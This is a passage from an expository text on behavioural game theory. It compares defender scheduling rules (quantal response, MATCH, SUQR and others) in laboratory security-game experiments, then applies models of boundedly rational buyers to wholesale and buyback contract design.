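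Yang and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used seven sets of payoffs and ten schedules for each, which made 70 games, and between 80 and 91 people played each one. The schedules came from rules that make different assumptions about the attacker:

- The exact rule assumes that he picks the gate with the highest expected payoff and breaks ties in the defender's favour.
- The prospect-theory rule assumes that he feels losses more than gains and misjudges probabilities, overweighting small ones and underweighting large ones, but then picks the best gate by that reckoning.
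- The near-optimal rule, called COBRA, prepares for the worst gate among those that look almost as good as the best. It also assumes that he pulls the stated probabilities towards equality.
- The maximin rule prepares for an attack on whichever gate is worst for the defender.
- The quantal-response rule assumes that he chooses by the logit formula.

The table gives the defender's average payoff in two of the seven sets, calculated from the guard probabilities and player choices that Yang and colleagues published.

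| Rule | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Maximin | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Near-optimal (COBRA) | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The exact rule did badly in the first set because its schedule made all eight gates worth between 1.6 and 1.7 to the attacker, which left him almost indifferent between them. The theory assumed he would choose gate 6, which would have earned the defender 2.7, but only 23% of players chose it. Another 36% chose gate 8, which had a guard just 7% of the time and where the defender could expect to lose 4.

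If the players had spread evenly over the eight gates, the defender would have averaged −0.8. An even spread alone therefore explains 3.5 points of the 4.3-point gap between the defender's predicted and actual payoffs. The remaining 0.8 comes from players favouring particular gates, above all the barely guarded gate 8.

COBRA failed in a different way. In the second set, it left gate 6 unguarded because it treated the gate as too poor a choice for anyone to attack. But 14% of players attacked it for a certain gain of 1, and the defender lost 6 each time. As discussed in an earlier section, a rule based on δ-optimal responses ignores large mistakes, and here that lowered the defender's average by 0.9.

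The quantal-response schedules beat maximin by a statistically significant margin in all seven sets, the exact rule in six, and COBRA in five. In the remaining comparisons with the exact rule and COBRA, the differences were not significant. The quantal-response schedules also beat the prospect-theory rule with standard parameters in all seven sets.

The logit model predicted the overall pattern of choices much better than exact theory did, but it was no better at predicting which gate an individual player would choose. On average, 67% of players did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff. Both models treat that gate as the most likely choice, so their predictions for individual players were wrong equally often. On a measure of the whole pattern, where zero is a perfect match, the logit model's error was about 0.22, compared with 0.76 for exact theory. Accuracy about the whole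 pattern is useful to a defender dividing guards among eight gates, who needs to know how many attackers will go to each.

Designing the schedule didn't require a very precise λ. Yang and colleagues tested one schedule with λ = 0.76, estimated from older data, and another with λ = 0.55, estimated from different workers on the same platform who had played games with the same seven sets of payoffs. The two performed about equally well.

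### MATCH: limiting the damage without a model

The next experiment reversed the ranking. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a rule called MATCH, which doesn't predict how often the attacker makes each mistake. It limits what each mistake can do to the defender:

defender's loss from a mistake ≤ β × attacker's loss from the same mistake.

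Each side's loss is measured against its payoff when the attacker picks his best gate. Among the schedules that obey the limit, the defender chooses the one with the highest payoff for her from that gate. With β = 0, no mistake may hurt her, and the rule gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin. With a very large β, the limit hardly matters, and she is effectively using the exact rule.

In the work-or-shirk example, a designer who wants the agent to work and sets β = 5 pays 7.5 on success. If the agent shirks by mistake, he loses 1 and the designer loses 5. The classical payment of 5 would break the rule. The agent would lose nothing by shirking, so the rule would allow the designer no loss, but she would lose 6.

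Unlike COBRA, MATCH has no cutoff. The loss it allows the defender from an attacker's mistake grows in proportion to the attacker's own loss, so no gate suddenly drops out of consideration. MATCH is also a mixed-integer linear program, and in tests with up to 50 targets it ran orders of magnitude faster than the quantal-response method it was compared with.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with quantal response in 104 sets of payoffs, using 8,823 games played by 363 people. They fixed β at 1 without tuning it and took λ from earlier work. MATCH earned the defender significantly more in 44 sets, quantal response did so in 6, and the other 54 showed no significant difference. If the rules had been equally good, chance would have produced about five significant results, so luck can't explain MATCH's lead.

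The logit model's predictions of people's choices also failed a standard test in 83 of the 100 new sets of payoffs. Even in the 17 sets where they passed, quantal response did better than MATCH in only three and did worse in two.

A poorly chosen λ might have caused quantal response's losses, so Pita and colleagues took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, estimated a separate λ for each from the earlier players' choices, and tested the new schedules on 41 people. MATCH won 8 of the 15 and quantal response won none. Because the sets were chosen from MATCH's earlier wins, its lead would probably have shrunk somewhat on a second test even without the new estimates, so they may have helped less than the drop from 15 wins to 8 suggests.

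The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although the games used the same rules and the same scale of payoffs. A λ close to zero can mean that the researcher is wrong about what the players are pursuing, as with the language models in the prisoner's dilemma. Even with a separate λ for each game, the logit model failed the test of fit in all 15 games.

### Replacing expected value

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit formula but changed the payoffs inside it. An exact attacker multiplies each reward and penalty by its probability. In their model, he instead adds up three numbers:

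score = w₁ × (chance of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty).

The weights estimated from 33 people who had played 10 games were −9.85 for the chance of a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. If the chance of a guard rises by 10 percentage points, a gate's score falls by 0.985, and its odds of being chosen over any other gate fall by a factor of 2.7. Offsetting this would take 2.7 more points of reward. If attackers compared expected values instead, a gate with a 40% chance of a guard, a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5 would need only about 2 more points to offset the same rise.

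This subjective-utility model, known as SUQR, matched the observed choices in 51% of a separate group of 100 games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the formula lowered the match rate to 44%, perhaps because the extra weights fitted noise in a small sample.

The new model still makes large errors. With the weights above, it predicts that 46% of attackers will choose gate 8 in the first game of Yang and colleagues when the defender uses the exact schedule. In fact 36% did, so the new model is closer than ordinary quantal response, which predicts about 12%. But the new model predicts that only 2% will choose gate 6, which had the highest chance of a guard and the lowest penalty for getting caught, and 23% chose it. Over all eight gates, the new model's error is only slightly smaller than the error from assuming that every gate is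 equally likely.

A schedule based on the new model nevertheless earned the defender more than MATCH did. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two in 22 sets of payoffs at a time, in experiments with 547 people who played 11,102 games.

| Attackers | New model significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
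| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The gains were often small. In the first row, the new model had the higher average in 16 sets, but in 8 of those it led by less than 0.4 points, in games where rewards and penalties run up to 10.

The 27 experts in the second row were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Nguyen and colleagues had no earlier data on such people, so they used the weights from online workers. The experts chose somewhat more precisely than the workers. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted the ordinary logit model to both groups, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. But the experts were still far from perfect, and a defender who assumed they chose perfectly did worse than one who used the new model in all 22 sets, and significantly worse in 19.

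The last two rows show the effect of refitting. Weights from games with 8 gates and 3 guards still worked in games with 24 gates and 9 guards, but less well. After Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated them from 388 choices in the larger games, the new model's significant wins rose from 8 to 11 and its losses fell from 3 to 1. The weights kept the same order of importance, but the chance of a guard counted for even more. The people whose choices were used for refitting came from the same platform as those in the test and played the same kind of game, which is the easiest case for a fitted model.

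### Did the gains come from noise or from bias?

The new model may have succeeded because it allows for random mistakes, or because it describes a systematic tendency to attack lightly guarded gates. Nguyen and colleagues also improved MATCH, and the results help distinguish between these explanations.

They first gave MATCH the new scoring formula, so that it measured the attacker's loss by his subjective score instead of his expected payoff. This version beat the original 11 to 3. They then kept expected payoffs but tuned β by simulating attackers who follow the new model, and this version beat the original 6 to 1. The new model won only 5 to 3 against a MATCH with both changes, with 14 sets undecided.

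Most of the advantage therefore came from the better description of what attackers find attractive. Once both rules used that description, it mattered much less whether the defender handled the remaining errors with a logit curve or a limit on losses.

Noise still matters, because a schedule that depends on people making exactly the predicted mistake is as fragile as one that assumes they make no mistakes. The prospect-theory rule has this weakness, since it allows for systematic bias but assumes that the attacker then picks the best gate without error. With its standard parameters, it lost to quantal response in all seven sets that Yang and colleagues tested. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, however, because prospect theory also describes a different bias from the one in SUQR.

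Yang and colleagues had already found a sign of the bias. They added extra weight to the least guarded gate in the logit model and tested the resulting schedules on 80 more people with four new sets of payoffs. In two of the sets, the ordinary quantal-response schedules left a gate nearly unguarded although an attack there would cause the defender a large loss. More than 10% of players attacked that gate. The adjusted schedules put more guards there, nobody attacked it, and the defender earned significantly more. In the other two sets, the least guarded gate was worth little to the defender, and the adjustment made no clear difference.

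### Price contracts between firms

A manufacturer who sells through a shop also has to design an incentive. Suppose the shop can sell 10 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 2 to make. The manufacturer's most profitable single wholesale price is 6. The shop then orders 2 units and sells them at 8 each, so the manufacturer earns 8 and the shop earns 4. Together they could have earned 16 by selling 4 units at 6 each.

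The manufacturer can capture the entire 16 by charging a fixed fee of 16 plus 2 per unit. She can also use a contract with two price blocks, charging 10 for each of the first two units and 2 for each further unit. The shop's bill is the same under both contracts for any order of two or more units. In theory, moving from one block to two raises a manufacturer's profit dramatically (Lim and Ho, 2007, *Designing Price Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers*), and in this example it doubles.

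Both contracts leave the shop with zero profit, so the shop is indifferent between ordering 4 units and ordering nothing. In *Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers*, Ho and Zhang (2008) tested contracts with a fixed fee in the laboratory. The fee did not raise channel efficiency, the share of the possible joint profit that the two firms earn, although theory predicts that it should.

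Random errors could produce this result. Suppose the shop orders whole units by the logit formula with λ = 1.

| Contract | Shop orders nothing | Channel efficiency | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 6 per unit | 1% | 72% | 8.0 |
| Fee of 16, then 2 per unit | 36% | 62% | 10.2 |
| Fee of 14, then 2 per unit | 7% | 90% | 13.0 |

A manufacturer who charges the fee that would be best if buyers chose perfectly loses more than a third of her sales, and efficiency falls instead of rising. She could undo most of this damage by lowering the fee by 2.

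But Ho and Zhang also found that the way the manufacturer presented the fee affected the outcome, although in theory it should make no difference. Logit noise can't explain this, because the formula uses only payoffs and so gives the same choice probabilities for two descriptions of the same bill. The shop's decision must have depended on something else, perhaps a particular dislike of paying a large sum up front.

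When errors are systematic, the designer can aim off to correct for them. Becker-Peth, Katok and Thonemann (2013), in *Designing Buyback Contracts for Irrational but Predictable Newsvendors*, fitted a behavioural model to buyers who order stock before they know demand, and then used it to set the contract. Under a buyback contract, the supplier refunds part of the price of unsold stock. A buyer who maximises expected profit keeps ordering until the chance that demand falls short of his order reaches

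(retail price − wholesale price) / (retail price − refund).

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the retail price is 12 and the wholesale price is 6. A refund of 4 gives a ratio of 0.75, so a perfect chooser orders 75 units. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that real buyers move a quarter of the way from the best order towards average demand, which is 50, so they order about 69. The supplier can get them to order 75 by raising the refund to 4.8, which would make a perfect chooser order 83. A supplier who assumed that buyers made purely random errors around the best order would have no reason to make this change.

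### Small stakes, practice and real attackers

The players in these security games had little money at stake. Yang and colleagues paid 50 cents plus 1 cent per point, and players earned an average bonus of $1.45 for 40 games, which took about 28 minutes. Choosing a gate that was one point worse cost a player one cent. If λ is constant per dollar, attackers who play for a dollar a point would choose almost perfectly, and a schedule built for λ = 0.76 would protect against mistakes they would rarely make.

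Pita and colleagues paid 15 cents per point, but only for a small sample of each person's games. The 15 values of λ in their retest average 0.57 per point, close to the 0.55 that Yang and colleagues estimated at 1 cent per point. This suggests people may judge differences relative to the scale of the game. But the comparison is weak evidence about stakes, because the two experiments also used different payoffs, and Pita and colleagues told players after each game how they had done.

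Practice is another difference between the laboratory and the field. Yang and colleagues gave no feedback until the end, so their players had almost no chance to learn which gates paid. In Erlei and Schenk-Mathes's hidden-action experiment, differences between treatments faded over the periods, so a designer who fitted a model to early behaviour might have misjudged later behaviour. In the traveller's dilemma, claims moved further from exact theory's prediction with practice when the penalty was small. Exact theory therefore does not always become the better guide as people gain experience.

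The security results also need independent replication. The three main papers used the same simulated airport and share an author, Milind Tambe, and the newest rule performed best in each. Nguyen and colleagues chose games in which the competing schedules differed, which makes it easier to detect which rule performs best but probably overstates how much the choice of rule matters in a typical game.

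Evidence from real attackers is harder to collect. For example, attacks on ports are so rare that we can't tell from the Coast Guard's quantal-response patrols in Boston whether a different schedule would have done worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fare evasion and illegal activity in forests could supply enough data to fit a model. A transport authority could test the designs directly by alternating between two inspection schedules and counting the evaders under each.

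Yang and colleagues propose that a defender without such data start from the laboratory value of λ and adjust it as evidence comes in. She could also start closer to the exact rule, which they describe as more conservative. In their experiments, though, the exact rule had some of the lowest worst-case payoffs of any rule they tested.
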